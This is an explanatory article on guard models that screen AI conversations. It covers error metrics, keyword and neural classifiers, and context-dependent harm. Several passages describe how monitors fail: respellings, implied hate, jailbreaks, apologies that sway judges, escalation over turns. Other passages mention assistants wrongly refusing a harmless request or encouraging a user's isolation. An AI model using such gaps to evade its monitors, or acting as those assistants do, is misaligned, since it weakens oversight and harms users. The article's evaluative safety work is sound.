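# Guard models that screen whole conversations, and whether they inherit the assistant's errors

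## What a guard model does and how its errors are counted

A guard model is a classifier that reads what a user and an AI assistant write to each other and labels it safe or unsafe. The assistant is a large language model, which its developers usually train to decline harmful requests, but that training fails often enough that many companies add a separate screen. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes three layers of protection: refusals trained into the model, system-level safety classifiers, and offline detection. Guard models belong to the second layer.

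Most recent guards are themselves language models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's guard of the same name, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta fine-tuned to give safety verdicts. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025), Anthropic builds its classifiers from its own Claude models, fine-tuning some for the task and prompting others with instructions.

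### The path of a message

In the fullest arrangement, the guard scores the user's message and, if it passes, also scores the assistant's reply before the user sees it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter called Jev, which estimated the probability that each request to a small language model was harmful. In one set-up, requests that scored below 0.3 went straight to the assistant, and the filter blocked those that scored 0.9 or above. For scores in between, the assistant wrote a reply, and the user received it only if Jev gave the reply a harm score below 0.5. Every request ended in one of four ways: the assistant answered it, the assistant refused it, the filter blocked the request, or the filter blocked the reply. The assistant's refusals are worth counting separately from the filter's blocks, since either could be the reason a system looks safe from outside.

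Chat products often show a reply while the assistant is still writing it, so a guard that screens output may have to judge unfinished text. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* says that a classifier can stop a reply partway through, and tells developers to discard the partial text.

A system can respond to a flag in several ways. The simplest is a block, which the user sees as a refusal. Another is to send the request to a different model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to someone planning harm. A milder response is to add instructions to the assistant's system prompt (the standing text that sets its behaviour) and still let it reply.

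A flag can also lead to a further check. In an example from *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an application may automatically block a cyber-abuse request that the guard flags with high confidence, but send a less certain flag on regulated advice to a larger classifier or a queue for human review. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, screen all traffic with a low-compute classifier and run a more compute-intensive one on whatever the first flags. Because a first-stage flag leads only to a second check, many more false alarms are acceptable at that stage than from a guard whose flag ends the conversation.

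Trained staff at OpenAI assess flagged conversations and accounts. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), they consider the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. The company may ban the account, and it notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. For the user, a wrong flag can therefore lead to anything from a slightly weaker answer to an investigation.

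### Request, reply and dialogue

A guard model may judge the user's request, the assistant's latest reply, or the whole dialogue, and its verdict on the same conversation can differ depending on which it judges. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo, where the request is safe but the reply is not. When a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant declines, only the request is harmful. Inan and colleagues argued that moderation tools built for social media did not distinguish between requests and replies, although users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it.

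One guard model can check either the user's message or the assistant's. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's family of guards, which use the same instruction template for both. The operator fills in the role and a definition of the risk, and the model answers yes or no.

Judging a whole dialogue is a different task, because the harm may lie in a pattern across messages. OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation. Developers also choose how much text counts as the dialogue. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. The same page says that a user whose conversation has moved to a weaker model can switch back, but the guard may fire again because the request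 that triggered it is still in the conversation.

All of these judgements depend on a policy, which lists harm categories and describes what counts as a violation in each. The original Llama Guard had six categories, including violence and hate, criminal planning, and suicide and self-harm. Llama Guard 3 uses fourteen, from a taxonomy by the industry consortium MLCommons. The guidelines for a category can be strict. For example, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources violates Llama Guard's original policy, even if the reply is entirely supportive. Anthropic calls the policy for its classifiers a constitution and uses it to generate training data.

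A guard is right or wrong only relative to a policy. *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish safety classifiers, faces this problem when it compares guards built on different lists of categories. A guard with a category for election content may flag a message correctly by its own rules, but a test without that category will count the flag as a false alarm. People also disagree when they share the same rules. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of 1,725 request-and-reply pairs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.55 on whether the request was harmful and 0.50 on whether the reply was. The "correct" labels in that test are majority votes, so a guard that occasionally differs from them is not always wrong.

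### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A guard's error is either a miss, when it labels harmful content safe, or a false alarm, when it labels harmless content unsafe. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, so a guard with 80% recall misses one in five. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

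Suppose a guard screens 100,000 dialogues, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. The guard has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, so it flags 800 of the harmful dialogues and misses 200. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Of the 1,790 flagged dialogues, 800 are harmful, so precision is only 44.7% despite the low false-positive rate. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure here because this guard scores 98.8%, while one that never flagged anything would score 99%.

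The cause is the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful. Better recall barely improves precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does nearly the same calculation for a defence that stops 90% of attacks, and precision rises only to 47.6%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. In the example above, a false-positive rate of 0.1% with the same recall would raise precision to about 89%.

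F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a guard cannot earn a good F1 by excelling at one of them. *YouthSafe* (2025) tested OpenAI's Moderation API on conversations that carry risks for young people and found a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.05. Its flags were nearly always right and it almost never raised one, and its F1 was 0.09. But F1 contains precision, and so it moves with the base rate as well. Here is the guard from the example, unchanged, on three kinds of traffic:

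| Harmful share of 100,000 dialogues | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 500 | 98.8% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 44.7% | 0.57 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% | 0.14 |

Test sets tend to resemble the top row, and real traffic can fall below the bottom row. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

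Measured guards show the same drop in precision. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned study of one commercial text-safety service, found 95.7% precision for the service's social-engineering detector on a test set that was about half harmful. For traffic with 1% harm, the measured rates imply a precision of roughly 18%, and Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound, which allows for the small sample, is 8.3%. Both figures are extrapolated from synthetic text. *Baszta* cites results from real Polish traffic in which a few percent of inputs were harmful. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small general-purpose guard, reached 11.4% precision, and a specialised Polish guard reached 77.7%. Broad detectors that flag freely look good on test sets with a lot of harmful text, so guards may rank differently when harm is rare.

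Most guards produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Anthropic chose a very cautious setting when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology questions and accepted many false alarms because it judged that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. After retraining the classifier on a more detailed constitution, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related hand-overs in its tests.

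AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes a guard's scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing guards across test sets. But it does not show how the guard performs at the threshold in use, which is what an operator most needs to know. The gambling-harm detector in Tuzhykov's study had an AUROC of 1.000, a perfect ranking, but still missed 14.4% of harmful cases because the service's threshold for recommending action was too high.

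For this reason many researchers report recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, often 1%. This choice of measure can change a conclusion. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting guards reason before they answered improved their overall accuracy, but at a 1% false-positive rate, one fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Even a 1% false-positive rate is high for a large service. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of all production traffic, so its false-positive rate cannot have been much above 0.05%.

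The false-positive rate depends on the harmless text in the test. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* lists rates of 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench, two collections of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Neither figure predicts the rate on ordinary conversation.

### The assistant's errors and the guard's evidence

The assistant also makes two kinds of safety error. Wrong compliance is helping when it should decline, and wrong refusal is declining when it should help. Rao and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process (a running program) and gets a lecture about violence. Harm labels would miss that mistake because the refusal is harmless text, so their guard, WildGuard, reports refusal separately from harm in the request and harm in the reply. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) measures the two errors as the share of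 harmful prompts that the assistant complies with and the share of harmless prompts that it refuses.

How much a guard's error matters depends on what the assistant does. If the guard misses a dangerous request but the assistant declines it, the user gets no harmful answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, finds that guards do worse on requests the assistant would answer, and concludes that developers should measure recall on those requests. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health assistant, similarly judges the guard and assistant together. It counts a failure only when a clinician has confirmed a risk of suicide or self-injury and neither the classifier's banner nor the assistant offered crisis resources. This is a fair measure of user safety, but it can miss a weakness in either the guard or the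 assistant when the other compensates for it.

Letting the guard read the assistant's replies is appealing because the harm may be in the reply, as in the tiger example. A reply can also show that a request that sounds bad is harmless. *Safe responses matter* (2026) shows cases in which a guard that considers the assistant's output passes harmless exchanges that another guard blocks. In a long conversation, the earlier replies may be the only record of what the user has already obtained.

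But the assistant wrote that part of the evidence, and the guard is supposed to be checking the assistant. The assistant may have complied with a dangerous request in a calm, helpful tone, or refused an innocent one as though it were a threat. Reading the assistant's replies may help a guard catch such mistakes, or it may lead the guard to repeat them by pointing it towards the wrong verdict.

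## Screening one message at a time with keyword lists and neural classifiers

A single-message classifier judges one message without the rest of the conversation, so the assistant's earlier replies cannot mislead it. Online platforms screened comments this way long before chatbots became common, first with lists of forbidden words and later with neural networks. Developers of AI products adopted both methods.

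### Keyword lists

A keyword filter first normalises the message, rewriting it in a standard form so that trivial differences do not matter. It may lowercase the text, strip accents, collapse repeated letters and replace digits that stand in for letters, so that "K1LLLL" becomes "kill".

The filter then either splits the text into words and looks each one up in the list (exact matching) or searches for anything that fits a short formula (pattern matching). For example, the formula `k *[i1] *l *l` allows any number of spaces between the letters and either an i or a 1 in second place, so it finds "kill", "k1ll" and "k i l l". It also finds "skill" and "painkiller", unless the formula requires the match to start and end at a word boundary.

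Finally, a rule turns the matches into an action. The simplest rule blocks any message that contains a match. More complex rules give each term a weight and block messages whose total exceeds a threshold, require two terms to appear together, or exempt harmless phrases such as "killer whale".

Keyword lists are fast and take little compute, and a moderator can see which entry caused a block and delete it. But they miss threats that use none of the listed words and block harmless messages that contain one. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) calls rule-based filters interpretable but brittle. Each new respelling needs a new rule, and the rules differ between writing systems. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of hate-speech tests in ten languages, needed different spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

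### From text to a score

A neural classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a keyword list. It first splits the message into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. A stack of network layers, called the encoder, then adjusts each vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "black" has a different vector in "black cats" than in "black people". BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used encoders, use the text on both sides of each token.

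The network summarises the message in one vector, *h*, and a small final component called a head turns that into a score for each harm category. In the simplest version, the score for category *k* is

s<sub>k</sub> = σ(w<sub>k</sub> · h + b<sub>k</sub>), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

The weights w<sub>k</sub> and the constant b<sub>k</sub> come from training, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the message for category *k* if s<sub>k</sub> reaches a threshold t<sub>k</sub>. Each category has its own score, so one message can trigger several categories or none.

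*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's first moderation model, which was built on a small GPT model instead of a BERT-style encoder. GPT models process text from left to right and normally predict the next token. The team replaced the model's prediction layer with eight separate heads, one each for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment and the most severe forms of the first three. Using separate heads caused less interference between categories than using one shared head with eight outputs.

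OpenAI replaced that line of models in September 2024 with omni-moderation, which is built on GPT-4o and accepts images as well as text, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). It covers thirteen categories, including a new one for advice on committing crimes. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, the service returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag. A developer can have the user's input and the assistant's output scored in one request. If the application streams the reply, the scores arrive only after the reply is complete, so this service cannot stop a harmful answer halfway through. The guide also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content it declines to provide.

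The other well-known service is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw subsidiary, which scores comments for attributes such as toxicity, profanity and attacks on identity. Its customers have included the *New York Times*, and in 2021 it processed 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Moderation*). Perspective is still in service as of October 2026, but its last day will be December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with migration (Jigsaw, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). The closure also affects researchers, many of whom use Perspective's scores to measure how toxic a language model's output is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a loss of research infrastructure.

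### Where the labels come from

Training a classifier requires many harmful examples, but ordinary traffic contains few. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, so annotators labelling random messages would see mostly harmless ones. The team instead used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. The model scored a large random sample of traffic, and annotators received some messages at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the messages chosen this way belonged to at least one harm category, compared with 3.4% of messages chosen at random.

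Markov and colleagues also checked the training labels. They split the data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged the examples where the model disagreed with the human label, then audited a sample of them. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged examples.

The team had GPT-3 write examples for rare categories. It also used synthetic text to correct a bias in an early version of the model, which had labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people, which made a hateful example, or an object such as a black blanket, which made a harmless one. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the model's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for detecting hate from 0.417 to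 0.551. AUPRC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of harmful items in the test.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes much the same process for the current model. The model's AUPRC on text ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, and is 0.790 for hate. OpenAI published this sheet in June 2026 but measured the scores on public test data at the model's release in September 2024, so they do not cover newer kinds of text. OpenAI still warns that the model may be biased against some demographic groups.

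### Setting the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives four harmful messages scores of 0.92, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.30, and four harmless ones scores of 0.60, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.7, it raises no false alarms but misses two harmful messages. At 0.5, it misses one and raises one false alarm. At 0.25, it misses none and raises two false alarms. No threshold gets all eight right, because one harmless message scores higher than two of the harmful ones, and correcting that order would take a better classifier.

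Like the gambling-harm detector in Tuzhykov's study, Perspective can rank messages well and still miss many harmful ones. Hartmann and colleagues tested it on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements about minority groups, half of them hateful. Its AUROC was 82.9%, but at the threshold they used, it missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

Developers can keep the provider's flags or set their own thresholds. NVIDIA's documentation page *OpenAI Moderations API* gives a sample rule that blocks a message if OpenAI's overall flag is on or the violence score is above 0.5. OpenAI designed omni-moderation's scores to match real probabilities, so about half of the messages with a score of 0.5 should be violations. But OpenAI tells developers that custom rules may need recalibration when it upgrades the model.

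### One message through both screens

Suppose a user writes, "My ex said he'll k1ll me. What should I do?" The keyword filter puts the text in lower case, changes "k1ll" to "kill", finds that word in its list and blocks the message, so someone asking for help after a threat gets a refusal. Without this normalisation, the filter would have allowed both this message and a user's own threat with the same spelling.

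The neural classifier splits the message into tokens, perhaps breaking "k1ll" into "k", "1" and "ll". The encoder adjusts the tokens' vectors using the rest of the sentence, including "said" and "What should I do?", which suggest that the user is reporting a threat. Suppose the heads then produce raw values of 0.5 for violence, −1.2 for threatening harassment and −4 for self-harm (numbers invented for this example). The classifier applies σ to turn these into scores of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.02. Under NVIDIA's sample rule, the violence score is high enough to block the message. If the developer raises the violence threshold to 0.7 and OpenAI's own flag is off, the message passes.

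Now suppose the ex writes, "You won't wake up tomorrow." The keyword filter finds no match. The neural classifier can catch this threat if it was trained on similar ones, but if the violence score is again 0.62, the threshold that allowed the victim's message will also allow the threat.

### Respelling, harmless mentions and implied harm

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of tests to find out which kinds of text these classifiers get wrong. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 29 functional tests. Each test checks one ability, such as recognising hate with altered spelling, and many compare a hateful sentence with a harmless one that uses nearly the same words. The final set has 3,728 cases, and five annotators checked each one.

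They tested Perspective in December 2020, counting a score of 50% or more for "identity attack" as hate. They also tested two BERT models, one trained on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications on some of the tests.

| What the text contains | Correct verdict | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
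| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| Hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |
| Hate with digits for letters | Hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 |
| Implied contempt for a group | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| Neutral mention of a group | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Praise of a group | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Hateful statement negated | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
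| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Slur reclaimed by its targets | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |

Perspective was the best of the three on every hateful test in the table and the worst on the last three tests. It flagged nearly every sentence of the form "No [group] deserves to die" and most sentences that quoted abuse to object to it. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models had partly learned simple keyword rules, such as treating every slur as hate. Such a classifier silences people who object to abuse or belong to the group under attack.

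Markov and colleagues found something similar when they probed OpenAI's model. They deleted tokens from training examples one at a time for as long as the model's score stayed high. This reduced the examples from an average of 722 characters to about 16. Around 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the model was usually responding to the right words. But it had also learned some irrelevant cues from its training data. It gave high hate scores to text with a "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets.

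Commercial classifiers still made many of these errors in 2024, when Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. The table gives results for these two services on three sets of human-written text. The first two sets consist mainly of harmless comments and openly hateful ones, and the third focuses on implied hate and stereotypes.

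| Test set | OpenAI false alarms | OpenAI misses | Perspective false alarms | Perspective misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (longer comments) | 17.1% | 25.6% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain (short posts) | 41.1% | 8.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| SBIC (implied hate) | 9.0% | 53.4% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Both services missed more than half of the implied hate. Such text may contain neither a slur nor the name of a group. One example from ToxiGen is the claim that a person's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. Coders who reviewed a sample of the misses by hand attributed 19% of OpenAI's and 24% of Perspective's to implied hate, and another 12% and 8% to an indirect or unfamiliar name for the group. They attributed only 2% of each service's misses to odd spelling, though these test sets contain few deliberate attempts to evade a filter.

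Hartmann and colleagues tested whether a group's name alone affected the score by changing only that name in otherwise identical sentences. "Gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average compared with the corresponding majority term. OpenAI's service had the least bias of this kind, but neutral sentences that named a group still made up 15% of its hand-coded false alarms. The coders also judged that 10% of OpenAI's supposed false alarms and 13% of Perspective's really were hateful, so some of the measured errors are mistakes in the test labels.

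OpenAI introduced omni-moderation the month after this audit ended, so the OpenAI figures describe the previous model. More recent tests of other guards on single prompts suggest that guards have improved but haven't solved the problem. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested four guard models, identified only as A to D. The guards' F1 scores ranged from 80.6 to 93.9 out of 100 on XSTest's dangerous-sounding requests, and from 75.9 to 81.5 on the test set that OpenAI published with its first moderation model.

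### From social media to chatbots

Most of the older classifiers learned from comments and posts, in which people state their views directly. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and a polite request for a hateful joke looks little like a hateful tweet. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this difference matters, using 10,166 opening messages that users had sent to an online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. It found that 7.1% of the messages were toxic. Some of these were jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick the assistant into breaking its rules.

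OpenAI's moderation service at the time caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages, and Perspective, at its recommended threshold of 0.7, caught 2.7%. Their flags were usually correct, with precision of 84.3% and 90.9%. HateBERT, a version of BERT for abusive language, caught 77.3% of the toxic messages, but only 6.3% of its flags were correct. OpenAI's service caught 10.5% of jailbreaks, and Perspective caught 1.2%.

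A lower threshold would have helped the two services somewhat, since messages with higher scores were generally more likely to be toxic. But in a trial on 720 messages, Lin and colleagues found no threshold that separated toxic from harmless messages well. To check whether the training data explained the poor results, they trained the same small encoder, RoBERTa-base, on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The F1 score was 28.4 after training on Jigsaw's dataset, 42.7 on a mixture of six older datasets, and 51.6 on ConvAbuse, the best single older dataset, which consists of abusive conversations with AI systems. Training on ToxicChat itself gave 72.1, and since the encoder was the same each time, the gain came from the training data.

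OpenAI had already seen the same effect with its own traffic. Markov and colleagues trained a self-harm classifier on about 90,000 public examples, and its AUPRC on real traffic was only 0.063. Adding synthetic examples raised it to 0.086, and also adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.621.

Newer guards do much better on ToxicChat than the 2023 services did, but the test is still hard. The four guards in Mohammad and Bayazıt's study scored between 52.9 and 78.9. These scores are not directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' F1 because they are macro-averages, which give equal weight to performance on harmful and harmless messages and tend to be higher when most messages are harmless. Even so, the best of the four scored less than seven points above the small encoder that Lin and colleagues trained in 2023.

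### Independence from the assistant's replies

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot's reply would help a classifier judge the user's message. They expected it to, since a refusal suggests that the request was toxic. The classifier's F1 score was 72.1 with the user's message alone, 63.3 with the reply alone, and 72.6 with both. The gain from adding the reply was too small to be significant. The study covered only the first message of a conversation. In later turns, a classifier that doesn't see the earlier messages will miss harm that only context reveals.

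A classifier that sees only one message at a time is protected from the assistant's earlier mistakes. If the assistant gave dangerous advice three turns ago, that reply can't make the user's next message look safer, because the classifier never receives it. This protection can be lost if developers paste several turns into one request. When the classifier is asked to judge a reply, the wording of that reply can also still affect the result. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found in *Safer or Luckier?* that adding an apology to the start of a reply made most of the language models they used as judges rate it as safer.

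A single-message classifier can also share the assistant's biases without reading anything the assistant wrote, because both may have learned from the same labels. Markov and colleagues point out that developers can use moderation classifiers to filter the data on which they train language models. If the classifier mistakes harmless mentions of gay people for hate, an assistant trained on the filtered data will have seen fewer such mentions. Models also helped produce ToxicChat's labels. Lin and colleagues used Perspective to set aside messages with very low toxicity scores, and GPT-4 to look for toxic messages that the annotators had missed. A classifier trained on these labels can pick up those models' blind spots, and if the assistant has the same blind spots, both can make the same mistake about a message.

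## Harm that only the conversation reveals

Context-dependent harm is harm that a reader can recognise only by reading other messages in the conversation. Single-message classifiers tend to miss it, so the value of dialogue guards depends partly on how common it is and whether a classifier can learn to recognise it.

### How harm can depend on context

In the simplest case, a reply is harmful only as an answer to the message before it. A user writes, "I'm worthless and everybody knows it," and the assistant replies, "You're probably right." The same reply would be fine if the user had guessed that it would rain. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, list six types of chatbot reply that can be safe alone but unsafe in context:

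- insulting the user indirectly, for example through sarcasm
- ignoring signs that the user's health or life is at risk
- giving medical advice that a general chatbot is not qualified to give
- agreeing with a toxic statement
- expressing a biased opinion about a social group
- taking sides on a sensitive topic

An exchange classifier reads the user's message together with the reply, so it has the evidence it needs for cases like these.

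A message can also refer to something in an earlier turn. A user mentions that his sister keeps a diary in her desk, and two turns later he asks, "How can I read it without her finding out?" Without the earlier message, "it" could be a birthday card the family is signing for her. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found this problem in tweets. Pronouns, omitted words and thoughts split across several posts left the meaning unclear until annotators read the rest of the thread.

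A series of requests can be harmful even when each one looks harmless. For example, a user might ask when a local running club meets, then which route it takes, then which stretch has no street lights, and then which members usually run alone at the back. A nervous new member might ask any of these questions, but together they could also come from a stalker. In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this pattern escalation. In the reverse order, which they call a context switch, the user states a harmful purpose first and then asks ordinary questions that serve it.

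Finally, a relationship that develops over many turns may become harmful. A lonely user tells a companion chatbot that it understands him better than his friends do, and the chatbot answers that it will always be there for him. Weeks later he mentions that he cancelled dinner with a friend to keep chatting, and it tells him how much it enjoys their evenings. Each reply is only affectionate on its own, but together they encourage him to withdraw from other people. A guard that reads only the last few turns will probably miss this, because no single message marks where the harm began.

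### The dispute over online comments

Researchers first measured the effect of context on online comments between people. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 randomly chosen comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers. A comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The groups' verdicts differed on only 13 comments (5.2%). The group that saw the context judged nine of these toxic and four not toxic.

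The team then collected labels for another 20,000 comments, half of them judged in context, and trained classifiers on them. Given the comment alone, BERT had an AUROC of 73.5% or 75.9%, depending on which labels it was trained on. Versions that were also given the previous comment scored between 73.3% and 74.6%. Perspective's AUROC rose from 79.3% to 81.9% when the team joined the two comments into one text, but the increase was not statistically significant. Pavlopoulos and colleagues concluded that context-dependent comments were probably too rare for the classifiers to learn from or to affect the test scores much.

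Menini and colleagues found a much larger effect. They had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets with and without the earlier tweets in the thread. The share labelled abusive was 18% without that context and 10% with it. Much of the change involved swearing between people who seemed to be friends. The correlation between profanity and the "abusive" label fell from 0.77 to 0.39 when workers saw the context.

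They also noticed that tweets with longer threads were less often labelled abusive, falling from 12% with one earlier tweet to 6% with more than five. Their counts show that part of this difference also appeared among workers who saw only the tweet, who labelled 20% of the first group abusive and 14% of the second. But context made more difference in long threads, where it removed 56% of the abusive labels, compared with 42% for tweets with one earlier tweet.

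*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on 10,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The yes-or-no verdict was the same with and without context for 94.7% of them, almost exactly as in the Wikipedia study. The share of annotators who called a comment toxic, a finer measure, was lower with context for 24.3% of comments and higher for 9.6%. Ten annotators labeled each comment without context and five different ones labeled it with context, so some of these differences may come from the annotators rather than the context.

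Context mostly made comments seem less toxic in the Twitter and Civil Comments data, but more toxic on Wikipedia. Thirteen changed verdicts are too few to establish a direction, but the larger Wikipedia sample showed the same pattern. Annotators called 0.6% of comments toxic without context and 1.5% of a separate set toxic with it. The results may differ because the platforms do. Friends often swear at each other on Twitter, whereas a hostile Wikipedia editor may prefer sarcasm, which can look polite without the comment it replies to.

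Context-dependent messages are evidently much more common in heated exchanges than in a random sample of comments. For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) used a list of hateful words to find 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments, each a comment and a reply. Annotators labelled the reply as hate, counter-speech (an objection to someone else's hate) or neutral, both with and without seeing the first comment. Of the replies labelled hateful in one condition, 42.6% had a different label in the other, though the study's table and text disagree on which condition was which. Their neural networks also did significantly better when they read both comments.

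Context can matter for few messages overall and still matter for most of the harmful ones. The Wikipedia comments behind the 5.2% figure are an example, though the numbers are small. Only 16 of the 250 comments were toxic in context, and nine of those looked harmless alone. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the verdicts of the annotators who saw no context would have been right about 94.8% of the comments but would have caught only seven of the 16 toxic ones. Four of its 11 flags would have been false alarms.

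### DiaSafety

Sun and colleagues aimed to collect only cases in which the safety of a reply depends on its context. Their dataset, DiaSafety, contains 11,492 pairs of a message and a reply, of which 5,181 are unsafe. Most of the pairs are real exchanges from Reddit forums where the team expected to find unsafe replies. The rest came from existing datasets and from chatbots that the team prompted with messages likely to provoke unsafe replies.

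The team first filtered out openly offensive replies. Annotators then read each remaining reply without the message it answered, and the team dropped any they judged unsafe. After that, the team labeled the rest in context. For three categories (insults to the user, ignored risks and biased opinions), three crowd workers read both messages and the majority decided. For medical advice and agreement with toxic statements, the team used classifiers to assign labels, which human checkers found to be 92% and 93% accurate. The team left out sensitive topics because people disagree too much about what counts as one.

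To measure the value of context, Sun and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based classifier for each of the five categories and combined the classifiers' predictions. One version received the message and the reply with a separator between them, and the other received only the reply. The table gives both versions' F1 scores out of 100.

| Correct label | With the previous message | Reply only |
|---|---|---|
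| Safe | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| Insults the user | 85.2 | 63.0 |
| Ignores a risk to the user | 77.2 | 59.2 |
| Gives unqualified medical advice | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Agrees with a toxic statement | 94.5 | 80.9 |
| Expresses a biased opinion | 66.0 | 48.6 |
| Average | 84.0 | 70.6 |

Context raised the average by 13.4 points, but the average without it was still 70.6. That is surprisingly high for a classifier that never saw the message that made the reply unsafe, so the replies must contain other clues. Sun and colleagues note that a classifier can recognise medical advice from the names of medicines and the wording of suggestions, whatever the user asked. Replies that agree with the user probably contain similar clues, since the team found those examples with a classifier that looks for expressions of agreement. In ordinary conversation, "I agree" is usually harmless, so a guard that had learned to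 flag it would raise many false alarms.

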